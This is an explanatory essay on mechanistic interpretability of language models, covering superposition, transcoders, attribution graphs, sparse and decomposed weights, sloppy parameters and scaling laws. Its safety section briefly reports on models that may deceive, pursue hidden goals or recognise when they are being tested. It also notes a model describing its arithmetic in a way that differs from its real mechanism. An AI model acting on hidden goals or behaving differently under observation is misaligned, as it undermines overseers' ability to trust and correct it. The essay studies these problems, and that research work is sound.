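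The number of possible networks can also be far larger than the number of values each weight can take. Ten weights with two possible values each can be set in 1,024 ways. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro stored each of its 1.6 trillion weights in 32 bits, each possible value would occur about 370 times on average, but the number of possible arrangements would still be far too large to write out.

Coveney and Highfield are right that rounding can do harm. They cite a study of a simple chaotic system in which 32-bit calculations gave wrong results in many cases, some catastrophically wrong. Coarse rounding would probably also harm ARC's trained ten-weight network, which depends on two quantities being equal to within one part in 2,048. The hand-built version does the same task using only +1 and −1, so it doesn't need such precision.

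## Which mechanisms have been found inside large language models, and how much do they explain?

Researchers have found mechanisms inside large language models, such as one for adding two-digit numbers and one for choosing a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. If mechanistic insight means insight into the model, these findings refute Coveney and Highfield's "None". But the known mechanisms explain only a small part of what any model does, and researchers disagree about whether a full account is possible or necessary.

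### More features than neurons

Looking at what activates each neuron mostly fails to explain how a language model works, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that the network represents more features than it has neurons.

Suppose a network has to represent three features, A, B and C, with only two neurons. It can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. To read a feature, a later unit multiplies each neuron's value by the matching number in that feature's direction and adds the results. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and ReLU turns the negative numbers into zero. The later units correctly detect only A, but the first neuron takes part in all three features, so nobody could tell what it stands for by looking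 at it alone.

If A and B are both present, each reads as 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together, and most features of text are rare. A model with thousands of neurons also has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, which hardly interfere with each other.

### Dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that tries to undo superposition. It has a dictionary of directions, often millions of them, and rewrites the model's activity as a sum of just a few:

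activity ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

The d's are the directions, and nearly all the a's are zero for any one token. Training penalizes both errors in the sum and the use of too many directions at once. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. They label each one after reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

The best-known example comes from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature in this model that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. The feature also affects the model's output. When Anthropic's researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

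But a list of features doesn't explain how the model gets from one to another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda pointed out in 2024 that a typical feature combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so a circuit that connects features through neurons soon becomes too large to study. They explored transcoders instead, which are wider substitutes for feed-forward layers. A transcoder learns to give the same outputs as the original layer for the same inputs, but with only a few units active at a time.

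Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built transcoders whose features read from one layer and can write to every later one (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features. On average, about 235 of them were active for each token.

With these features, researchers can draw an attribution graph, which shows how the features active on one prompt lead to one output token. The method keeps the attention patterns fixed at their values for that prompt and adds "error nodes" for the transcoder's errors, so that the numbers match the original model's exactly. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier ones. If one feature has an activity of 4 and its weight to a second is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the second feature's input.

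A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by changing some features in that model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

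### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers 95 when given the prompt "calc: 36+59=". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this computation and found two main parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for the approximate size of each number feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds another for "the sum is near 92". The other path works out the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a lookup feature for that pair of digits, and this feeds a feature for "the sum ends in 5". In the last layers, the results of the two paths come together. Of all the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so it wins. (A third path, of medium precision, also contributes.)

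Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs the lookup step. A feature fires when its input passes a threshold, and that input is a sum f(a) + g(b), where f(a) depends only on the first number and g(b) only on the second. A feature that took its input directly from the two numbers and fired only when they add up to 5 would have to fire for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3) would both have to be above the threshold. But the same four terms also make up f(1) + g(3) and f(2) + g(4), so at least one of these would be above it too, and the feature would also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A network of this kind therefore can't get from two numbers to their sum in one step, so it uses features for particular pairs of digits as an intermediate step.

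To check the graph, the researchers set groups of features in the original model to the negative of their normal values. When they did this to "ends in 6", the last-digit path collapsed but the size path hardly changed. The model then confidently output 98, as if the last digits were 9 and 9, but suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers. It is better supported that the two paths are independent, since suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit path.

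The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. In a list of scientific references, it was active just before the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume came out in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. So the model reuses the feature in other contexts that need addition, rather than having simply memorized the string "36+59=95".

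When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in school (add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens) instead of the mechanism above. The attribution graph for this longer prompt still contained the same features as before.

Coveney and Highfield's comparison to a look-up table is partly right here, since the model has apparently memorized the 100 sums of one-digit numbers, as many people have. But the table is only part of the mechanism, which combines those sums with the rough estimate to cover the 10,000 sums of numbers below 100.

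Lindsey and colleagues found other mechanisms in the same model. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activates features for Texas and uses them to reach Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, it answered "Sacramento". In about half of the rhyming poems they examined, features for a possible last word of a line, such as "rabbit", were active before the model began that line. When they injected one of two planned words into 25 other poems, the line ended in that word 70% of the time.

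These cases fit the usual definition of a mechanism. They give insight into the model, but nobody learned anything new about arithmetic or Texas from them.

### Models with most of their weights removed

Transcoders replace the model's weights with new ones, so Coveney and Highfield could still reply that the original weights mean nothing. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) dealt with the weights directly in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. At OpenAI, they trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

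They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still do the task when every other component was frozen at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted text equally well.

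The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections, few enough to list on one page with the function of each connection. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

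A different circuit determines whether a Python list should end with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for "open bracket" over all the earlier tokens and outputs two brackets if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted from this mechanism that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

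The main drawback of sparse models is that they take 100 to 1,000 times more computing to train and run than dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models, and found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, picked because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The bracket circuit is already much less tidy than the one for quotation marks, and its six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

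*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models have a meaning that people can state and check, far more than in dense models. These weights were also fitted to data, so fitting alone doesn't make a weight meaningless. The more likely cause is that ordinary training doesn't favor keeping different functions in separate weights.

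### Splitting the weights of an ordinary model

Researchers can also take an ordinary dense model and look for meaningful pieces of its weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, did this for a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each of its 24 main weight matrices as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

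Each piece of a matrix responds to one pattern, v, in its input x and outputs one pattern, u, multiplied by v·x. If x contains none of v, the piece outputs nothing. A matrix may have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

Many such sums are possible, but most would be meaningless. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained the pieces so that any one token needs as few of them as possible. It must also be possible to remove any combination of the other pieces without changing the output much, even when an adversary picks the most damaging combination. This requirement rules out solutions in which each piece memorizes the answer to one input, because such pieces would interfere with each other.

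Only about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces ended up in use, with an average of 205 used per token. Many had recognisable functions. Some responded to the first character of an emoticon, and rewriting one of these by hand made the model complete emoticons with a surprised face. But Bushnaq and colleagues admit they cherry-picked this case, and a conventional method trained on 947 examples changed the emoticons with fewer side effects.

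The pieces do not capture everything the model can do. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces that seemed necessary for each token, the average penalty rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The higher figure means that the typical probability of the correct token fell by about a quarter. The original model had already reached these levels after 8% to 12% of its training. This sounds terrible, but an earlier sparse autoencoder with 16 million features lowered GPT-4 to about the 10% level by replacing just one of its layers. (The models are so different that the comparison is very rough.)

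DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 24,000 times as many parameters as this model, and it is doubtful that the method would work at anything near that size. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tried it on single matrices from larger models. They showed a language model five texts, four that activated one piece and one that belonged to a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. For a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, the judging model was right 20% of the time, no better than guessing.

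Cao and colleagues' own method ties each piece to a feature in the model's activity and scored 62% on the same test. The gap is large, though a team's own method can be expected to win its own comparison. They also applied the method to Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. But they split only one matrix in each of the three models they compared, so nobody has yet taken apart a whole model of that size in this way.

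### What tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into Claude 3.5 Haiku for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The estimate is rough and depends on what the researchers found satisfying, but it is probably the most useful one available.

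Part of the problem is that the transcoder copies the model imperfectly. Even with 30 million features, its reconstruction error in Haiku was 21.7%. A copy of a smaller research model had about half that error, but when it ran entirely on its own features, its most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. In one attribution graph, for a request to write malware disguised by scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The researchers could see features that led to a refusal but not what had activated those features.

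The graph also treats the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain them. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt" again. The model predicts "Sally", and the graph shows that this comes from the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the more interesting step, which is why the model attended to that word. Earlier research on small transformers had already explained this step by the fact that the word follows "Aunt". Similarly, on multiple-choice questions, the graph shows that the model copied the letter B but not how it identified B as the right answer.

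The features may also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and larger dictionaries tended to make features narrower still. The labels can be wrong too. The researchers first took the lookup feature for 6 and 9 to mean "the sum ends in 5" because they had judged it only by example texts. They noticed the mistake because they could test every pair of numbers, but nobody can test every relevant input for a feature related to, say, refusing a request.

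In March 2025, the same month that Anthropic published these studies, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that they had used a great deal. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, AI Frontiers, 2025) cites this as part of a case against the whole approach. Their decision counts against the tool, but it is weaker evidence about whether mechanisms exist.

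### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a circuit that gives the right output may not be the one the model uses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in very small networks, several incompatible circuits can fit the same behaviour. This can easily happen when a network has two paths that each produce the right answer. A researcher who deletes everything except one path will find it sufficient, whichever path they keep.

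Bushnaq and colleagues' four-layer model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". They searched for the smallest set of the model's pieces that would still predict "her" and found six. Four carry information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost", and two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six pieces, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

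The six pieces are enough to produce "her", but they are not a complete explanation, because they don't suppress the parts of the model that would predict something else. When an adversary chose which of the supposedly unnecessary pieces to put back, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that took the adversary into account kept 150 pieces, and with these the probability fell only to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues do not try to explain all 150. They suspect that many published circuits have the same weakness as their small one, because the usual methods for finding circuits don't include an adversary.

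Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm rule for how strict the adversary should be. Given enough time, it could ruin the output of the full decomposition too. They think it is unfair to count some of this damage against the decomposition, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference that would never matter in practice.

Transcoders can also replace the model's real computation with a simpler one. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a one-week project, tested them on a small artificial network whose true circuit had several steps. The transcoder represented that circuit as a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same outputs. The penalty for using many features encouraged this, since the one-step circuits needed fewer of them.

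Something similar may have happened in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which traced how the 2019 model GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work had found neurons that promote years later than the start year in the prompt. The transcoder's features also promoted late years, but the most influential ones depended little on the start year. One promoted "62" even when the war began in 1790.

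Some circuits are still better than others. Researchers can reject many of them by intervening in the original model, as they did for addition, and the stricter test ruled out the six-piece account of "her". Two accounts may also agree at one level of detail and differ at another, as the Clock and the Pizza do in modular addition. But a circuit that only reproduces the right output is weak evidence about how the model works.

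### How much understanding would be enough?

The gaps have led to a dispute about what mechanistic interpretability should aim for, much of it about safety. Developers want to know whether a model might deceive people or pursue a hidden goal, which its behaviour in tests may not reveal.

In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that systems as complex as language models cannot be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to understand, and that years of effort have "failed to provide insight into AI behavior". If they are right about compression, inspecting a model's parts will never be enough to call it safe, and people will have to judge its safety by how the whole system behaves.

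Their claim about the lack of insight is too strong, given the addition circuit and the bracket prediction. Their worry about compression is more serious, and some researchers they criticize share it. Lindsey and colleagues write that a faithful description would apparently need an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". Gao and colleagues accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Still, a model too complex to describe as a whole may contain many parts simple enough to describe.

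Other researchers still want to reverse-engineer whole models. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for this in an April 2025 essay and hoped for something like an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. Bushnaq and colleagues want to explain single predictions first, then combine those explanations to cover more and more of the model's behaviour until they account for all of it. A nearly complete account would be useful for safety because someone who had searched the whole model for a mechanism of deception and found none would have a good reason to trust it.

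Current methods are far from this. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding nothing wrong with a model should lower suspicion only modestly, because their tools could easily have missed a problem. ARC's standard is even stricter. Gao and colleagues suggest a less demanding compromise, training a sparse model to match a dense one only in a narrow set of important situations, such as those involving deception.

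Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on full reverse-engineering as its main goal in late 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team proposes starting from specific safety problems and measuring progress on test tasks that stand in for them. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives an example from Anthropic, where researchers wanted to deal with a Claude model's tendency to recognise when it was being tested. Adding a direction to the model's activations worked better than more complicated methods.

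This camp considers partial understanding enough if it adds to other safeguards. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, sums up the hope as picking up 90% of the concepts a model is using 90% of the time. Taken literally, that means catching 81% of all uses and missing nearly one in five. This might be tolerable if the misses were random and other methods caught most of them, but it would be much worse if the tools always missed the same few concepts and one of those was deception.

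Some critics think *A Pragmatic Vision* gives up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once interpretability has to beat simpler methods on test scores, only work that raises scores will survive, whether or not it leads to understanding. A reader of the original post commented that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. That is true, but the same argument could be used to defend any line of research that failed, and the pragmatic researchers want a way to tell promising research from unpromising research.

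Besides safety, scientific insight is a reason to want more than a warning system. Amodei points out that AI has become good at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but that the patterns it finds often "don't impart biological insight". Coveney and Highfield make a similar point. Amodei thinks interpretability can help, and cites recent papers as evidence. To gain such insight, biologists would have to identify the concept a model is using, not just detect that it is using one, and then check in real cells whether the concept corresponds to anything.

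## Can a few effective parameters describe a model that has billions?

A few effective parameters can, up to a point, describe a much larger model. The behaviour of many models in physics and biology depends strongly on a few combinations of their parameters and hardly at all on the rest, and the same seems to be true of neural networks. In physics, this helps explain why simple laws work. In language models, it has led to new ways to adjust a model's behaviour, but nobody has yet turned it into a short account of how a model works.

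### Two decay rates

Researchers call a model "sloppy" if its predictions depend mostly on a few combinations of its parameters. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, give a small example, the sum of two decaying quantities:

y = e^(−k₁t) + e^(−k₂t)

Here t is time, and k₁ and k₂ are the decay rates. If both rates are 1, y is 0.736 at t = 1. Raising both rates to 1.1 lowers y to 0.666. But if one rate rises to 1.1 and the other falls to 0.9, y only changes to 0.739, because the slower decay almost makes up for the faster one. Measurements of y therefore determine the sum of the rates quite precisely but provide very little information about the difference.

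The Fisher information matrix quantifies this. It has one row and one column for each parameter. If the model gives an observation probability p, the entry for parameters i and j is the average of (∂log p/∂θᵢ)(∂log p/∂θⱼ) over the observations that the model predicts. For measurements with random errors of size 1, the entry is the sum of (∂y/∂kᵢ)(∂y/∂kⱼ) over the measurement times.

In the example, the two slopes are −te^(−k₁t) and −te^(−k₂t). When both rates are 1, the slopes are equal, so all four entries of the matrix are the same, at 0.23 for measurements at t = 1, 2 and 3. The eigenvalues of this matrix measure how sensitive the predictions are to different combinations of parameters. The eigenvalue is 0.46 for the sum of the rates and 0 for the difference. At rates of 1.1 and 0.9, the smaller eigenvalue is no longer zero, but it is still about 250 times smaller than the larger one,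 so determining that combination as precisely as the other would take about 250 times as much data.

Physicists call the important parameter combinations stiff and the others sloppy. In *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) report that in larger models each eigenvalue is typically smaller than the one before by a roughly constant factor. No clear boundary then separates the combinations that matter from those that don't, so the number of effective parameters depends on how much accuracy someone wants.

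The eigenvalues also depend on units. Measuring a rate in kilohertz instead of hertz changes them without changing any prediction. Similarly, in a network with ReLU, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and constant by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the outputs. By this measure, the predictions then become 100 times less sensitive to the incoming weights and 100 times more sensitive to the outgoing ones.

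### How details disappear in physics

*Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) studies particles that hop along a row of sites. Seven parameters set how likely a particle is to stay where it is or move to one of six nearby sites. After one hop, the number of particles at each site reveals each parameter directly, so all seven matter equally. After many hops, the predictions depend mainly on three combinations of the parameters: the rate at which particles appear or vanish, their average drift, and how fast they spread out. These are the quantities in the standard equation for diffusion.

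Two invented hopping rules show how the details get lost. Under the first, a particle stays, moves left or moves right with equal probability. Under the second, it stays 28 times out of 36, moves one site 6 times and jumps three sites twice, with left and right equally likely. After one hop, 33% of the particles are still at the starting site under the first rule and 78% under the second. After 100 hops, about 4.9% are there under both, because by then the distribution depends almost entirely on the drift and the average squared hop, and both rules have a drift of zero and an average squared hop of two-thirds.

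Machta and colleagues found something similar in the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. Their version had 13 parameters, one for an outside magnetic field and 12 for how nearby magnets influence each other. They set the model to its critical point, where a material is on the verge of becoming magnetic, then looked at fewer and fewer of the magnets. Only two combinations of parameters stayed important, the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of the outside field.

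Neither model was sloppy when observed in full detail, so sloppiness depends on which observations someone cares about as well as on the model.

Transtrum, Quinn, Sethna and others argue that physics has simple laws because microscopic detail compresses in this way. Over large distances and long times, a liquid's motion depends only on its viscosity and density, however complicated its molecules are. Applying Newton's law to an apple likewise requires its mass but not the arrangement of its atoms. Transtrum and colleagues suggest that this is also why people can understand a complicated world.

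This argument is attractive, but Freeborn (2024), in *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning*, points out that simplifying a theory this way requires regularities that make some of the detail redundant. Machta and colleagues add that many sciences outside physics have no clear gap between the scale of the parts and the scale of the observations. Models in those sciences may still be sloppy, but researchers can't simplify them with the systematic methods that work in physics.

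### When does a smaller model explain more?

Some sloppy models outside physics lead to simpler explanations. Transtrum and colleagues describe a model with 48 parameters and 29 equations of how cells respond to a growth factor. A reduced version with 12 parameters and six equations fits the same data and makes the same predictions.

The reduction removes one parameter at a time. It starts with the combination of parameters that matters least and changes it until the model reaches a limit. In one step, two constants become infinite while their ratio stays fixed, so the ratio can replace them. One of the 12 final parameters combines seven of the original reaction constants. A biologist can still say which reactions it stands for and whether it would rise or fall if a drug slowed one of them.

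But *Simulating is not always understanding* (Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues, 2026) calls sloppiness a "friend of prediction" that can make mechanistic understanding harder. If a model gives the right output for a wide range of internal values, that output is poor evidence that any particular values, or the processes they describe, are correct.

Gelens and colleagues use the cell cycle in frog embryos as their example. A model with 13 free parameters and one with three produce almost the same oscillations. In the larger model, many different sets of internal rates give a period of about 40 minutes, so matching the period doesn't reveal the rates. The smaller model replaces several reactions with a response that biologists have measured directly, in which a group of proteins flips between two states like a switch. It shows that the cycle can run on such a switch, and the larger model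 describes how molecules might produce one. The researchers recommend comparing models at several levels of detail to find out which details matter.

These cases suggest that if a small set of effective parameters is used to describe a language model, someone should be able to say what each parameter stands for and what would happen if it changed.

### The curvature of language models

Researchers use the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average penalty, to look for stiff and sloppy combinations of weights in a network. The Hessian is closely related to the Fisher matrix, and *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) notes that the two agree for a fully trained network with enough data. Each eigenvalue λ measures how sharply the penalty curves in one direction. If training has reached a minimum, moving the weights a small distance s in that direction raises the penalty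 by about λs²/2.

The Hessian of a deep network's loss usually has a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero, a pattern that Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022) analyzed in *On the Power-Law Hessian Spectrums in Deep Learning*. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) reports the same pattern in a GPT-style model trained on Shakespeare's text, which was small enough for the researchers to compute the entire matrix. The largest eigenvalue was about 217. If the curvature stayed the same, moving the weights by 0.1 along its eigenvector would raise the loss by about 1.1. The same move in most other directions would have almost no effect.

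The full Hessian matrix for a billion weights would have a billion billion entries. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, avoid writing it out by shifting all the weights slightly in some direction, first forward and then backward, and comparing the gradients. In Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, a few large eigenvalues were clearly separated from the rest, but only when the shift was neither too small nor too large.

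Granziol and Juarev also applied the method to an OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters and found some large negative eigenvalues. These mean that the model was not at a minimum for the test text, so the simple picture of a valley with a few steep sides doesn't quite apply. They call this result "only indicative" because they don't know exactly how OpenAI trained the model or on what data.

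Another of their results suggests that a mechanism will be hard to read from the stiff directions. When they treated each of the 28 layers of a 600-million-parameter Qwen model separately, the error was nearly as large as the quantity they wanted to calculate. A stiff combination may therefore mix weights from many layers, whereas a circuit consists of parts that researchers can identify.

A low average sensitivity can also hide important knowledge. Suppose a model needs a fact for one token in a million, and losing that fact would raise the penalty on that token by 5. The average penalty would rise by only 0.000005, so the combination of weights that stores the fact would look sloppy, even though it determines whether the model gets the fact right. Similarly, the hopping-particle parameters that mattered after one hop became almost invisible after many.

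### Where the simplicity comes from

*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) discusses experiments that compared networks by their predictions, which avoids the problem of units. The networks classified small photographs, had between 0.6 million and 50 million weights, and differed in design and training method. As the networks learned, their predictions followed similar paths. Fifty dimensions accounted for 98% of the variation in the distances between predictions, although the predictions could in principle have varied in hundreds of thousands of dimensions or more.

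Mao and colleagues think the networks followed similar paths because of the task and the data. The networks could have behaved differently, since such networks can learn even random labels. In real images, sounds and text, a few patterns account for much of the variation, and networks learn those first. Even simple linear models followed similar paths. The paper's mathematics covers only linear models and close relatives, so the explanation is plausible but unproven for deep networks.

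If they are right, the few dimensions are as much a description of the subject as of the network. That would be encouraging for people who want to learn about the subject from a model. But the dimensions come from a statistical summary of the predictions, and the experiments didn't include language models or identify what each dimension means.

### Coveney's own attempt

In their article against "pure AI", Coveney and Highfield mention that Coveney and Wouter Edeling were working on a way to capture an AI system's key behaviour with far fewer parameters. The result appears to be Edeling and Coveney (2026), *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*.

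The method starts with a trained network and finds the few directions in which the penalty curves most sharply. It then shifts the weights randomly along these directions and uses the spread of the resulting predictions to estimate the network's uncertainty. Edeling and Coveney keep adding directions until a range that should contain 90% of new measurements actually contains 90% of them.

One of their networks has about a million weights and predicts the strength of concrete from eight properties of the mixture. It needed only three directions. The 1,000 most sensitive weights, or 0.1% of the total, accounted for 95% of the sensitivity along those directions.

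This doesn't mean that three numbers could replace the network. Each direction is itself a list of a million numbers, and the shifts only adjust the original million weights, which still do all the predicting. The count also depends on a choice of statistical rule. For a smaller network with 2,701 weights, Edeling and Coveney's preferred rule needed two directions and the standard Bayesian rule needed 31. With more data, the standard rule needed 43. (It treats the stiff combinations as known ever more precisely, so the remaining uncertainty has to come from elsewhere.)

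Edeling and Coveney also tested a small language model for chemistry, with about 1.6 million weights, which writes molecules as strings of characters. Normally, 8,692 of every 10,000 strings were valid molecules. Random shifts along one direction reduced this to 6,863, and shifts along three reduced it to 4,435. Many of the strings also became longer, which suggests that these directions affect how the model determines where to end a string. This is a small, vague insight into the model and provides none into chemistry.

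Edeling and Coveney still describe the weights as having no physical interpretation. They aimed to measure uncertainty, which doesn't require knowing what a direction means. They leave fine-tuned large language models to future work.

### Thirteen trained numbers

Fine-tuning a language model can require training only a few numbers. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of adjustable values with which training still works nearly as well as usual. Researchers argued in papers from 2018 and 2020 that it is often far below the number of weights. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) improved a model with 7.6 billion parameters at school mathematics by training only 13 numbers.

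Their method leaves every original weight matrix W frozen and adds a small correction:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V contain the two strongest directions of W and their singular values. The P's are fixed random matrices that mix these directions in different ways. Training adjusts only the v's, which determine how much of each mixture to add. Many matrices share the same v's.

With 13 such numbers, the model's score on the GSM8K word problems rose from 76% to 91%. But a table in the same paper gives a starting score of 88.2%, taken from other researchers' tests, which would make the gain less than four points. The average over six mathematics tests, probably a better guide, rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% after training all the weights.

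The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, as much as the sentence "Please think step by step." They are therefore unlikely to contain much mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. Some of their other results fit this idea. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers, and Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems in earlier training, needed about ten times fewer than Llama models.

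The training method also matters. The 91% came from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems and is rewarded for correct answers. When Morris and colleagues trained the same 13 numbers on example solutions instead, the model reached only 83%. They think this is because a reward depends only on whether the answer is right, while an example solution contains many details that the model tries to copy, most of them irrelevant.

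*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that adding trained vectors to a model's activations often worked nearly as well as training all its weights. The paper treats this as evidence that the model already had the reasoning ability. However, this conclusion relies on the assumption that such a vector can only amplify existing features, which is close to the conclusion itself.

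A small set of trained parameters might still be easier to interpret than a large one. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) limited the change to each matrix to one input pattern and one output pattern. In a model with 32 billion parameters, this recovered 73% to 90% of the benefit of full fine-tuning while training about 0.03% as many parameters, or around ten million. Some of the patterns seemed to have a clear meaning. But the researchers had to use more than 50 times the normal strength to steer the model with them, and the model then kept writing "Wait".

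*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that people can understand a change to a model just because it is small. A single direction has to carry everything that fine-tuning changes in its matrix, so it is bound to mix several meanings. The paper cites evidence that such directions are about as hard to interpret as ordinary neurons. Even a perfectly clear change would explain only the difference between two models, not the billions of frozen weights that do most of the computation.

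### Five constants for a whole family of models

There is a much more compact description of language models, but it leaves out nearly everything about how they work. A scaling law predicts a model's average penalty L from its number of parameters N and its number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the penalty that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the penalties added by having too few parameters and too little data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) fitted the formula to hundreds of models and got E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. With these values, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens should have a penalty of 1.94. Giving the model ten times as many parameters would cut the parameter term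 by a little more than half.

Scaling laws let developers estimate how good a model will be before they spend money on training it. Like a good physical law, they also predict the effect of changes that nobody has made. But their constants depend on the training text, the tokenization and the model's design, so they don't carry over to every case as Newton's gravitational constant does.

The formula's parameters are also sloppy, meaning that they can change a lot with little effect on its predictions. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to data they had recovered from one of Hoffmann's graphs. Their value of B was about 2,085, five times larger than the original, and b rose to 0.37. Yet their formula gives the 70-billion-parameter model a penalty of 1.97, which differs from the original prediction by less than 2%. This makes it hard to find a meaning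 in the value of B.

The scaling law summarizes models' behaviour without revealing the mechanism behind it. Two models with the same loss could add numbers in completely different ways. The law is closer to Kepler's description of planetary orbits than to Newton's explanation of them, at least until someone derives its exponents from the structure of language.

### The training recipe

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that people should try to understand a network through its architecture, objective and learning rule, because these can be described compactly. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training it has millions of weights. They suspect that brains should be understood in the same way.

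This is a sensible proposal, and a recipe can explain things that the weights alone do not. Networks that learn addition on a clock can switch methods when researchers change the strength of attention, and some generalize only if training penalizes large weights. Someone who knows the recipe can change one part of it and see what difference that makes.

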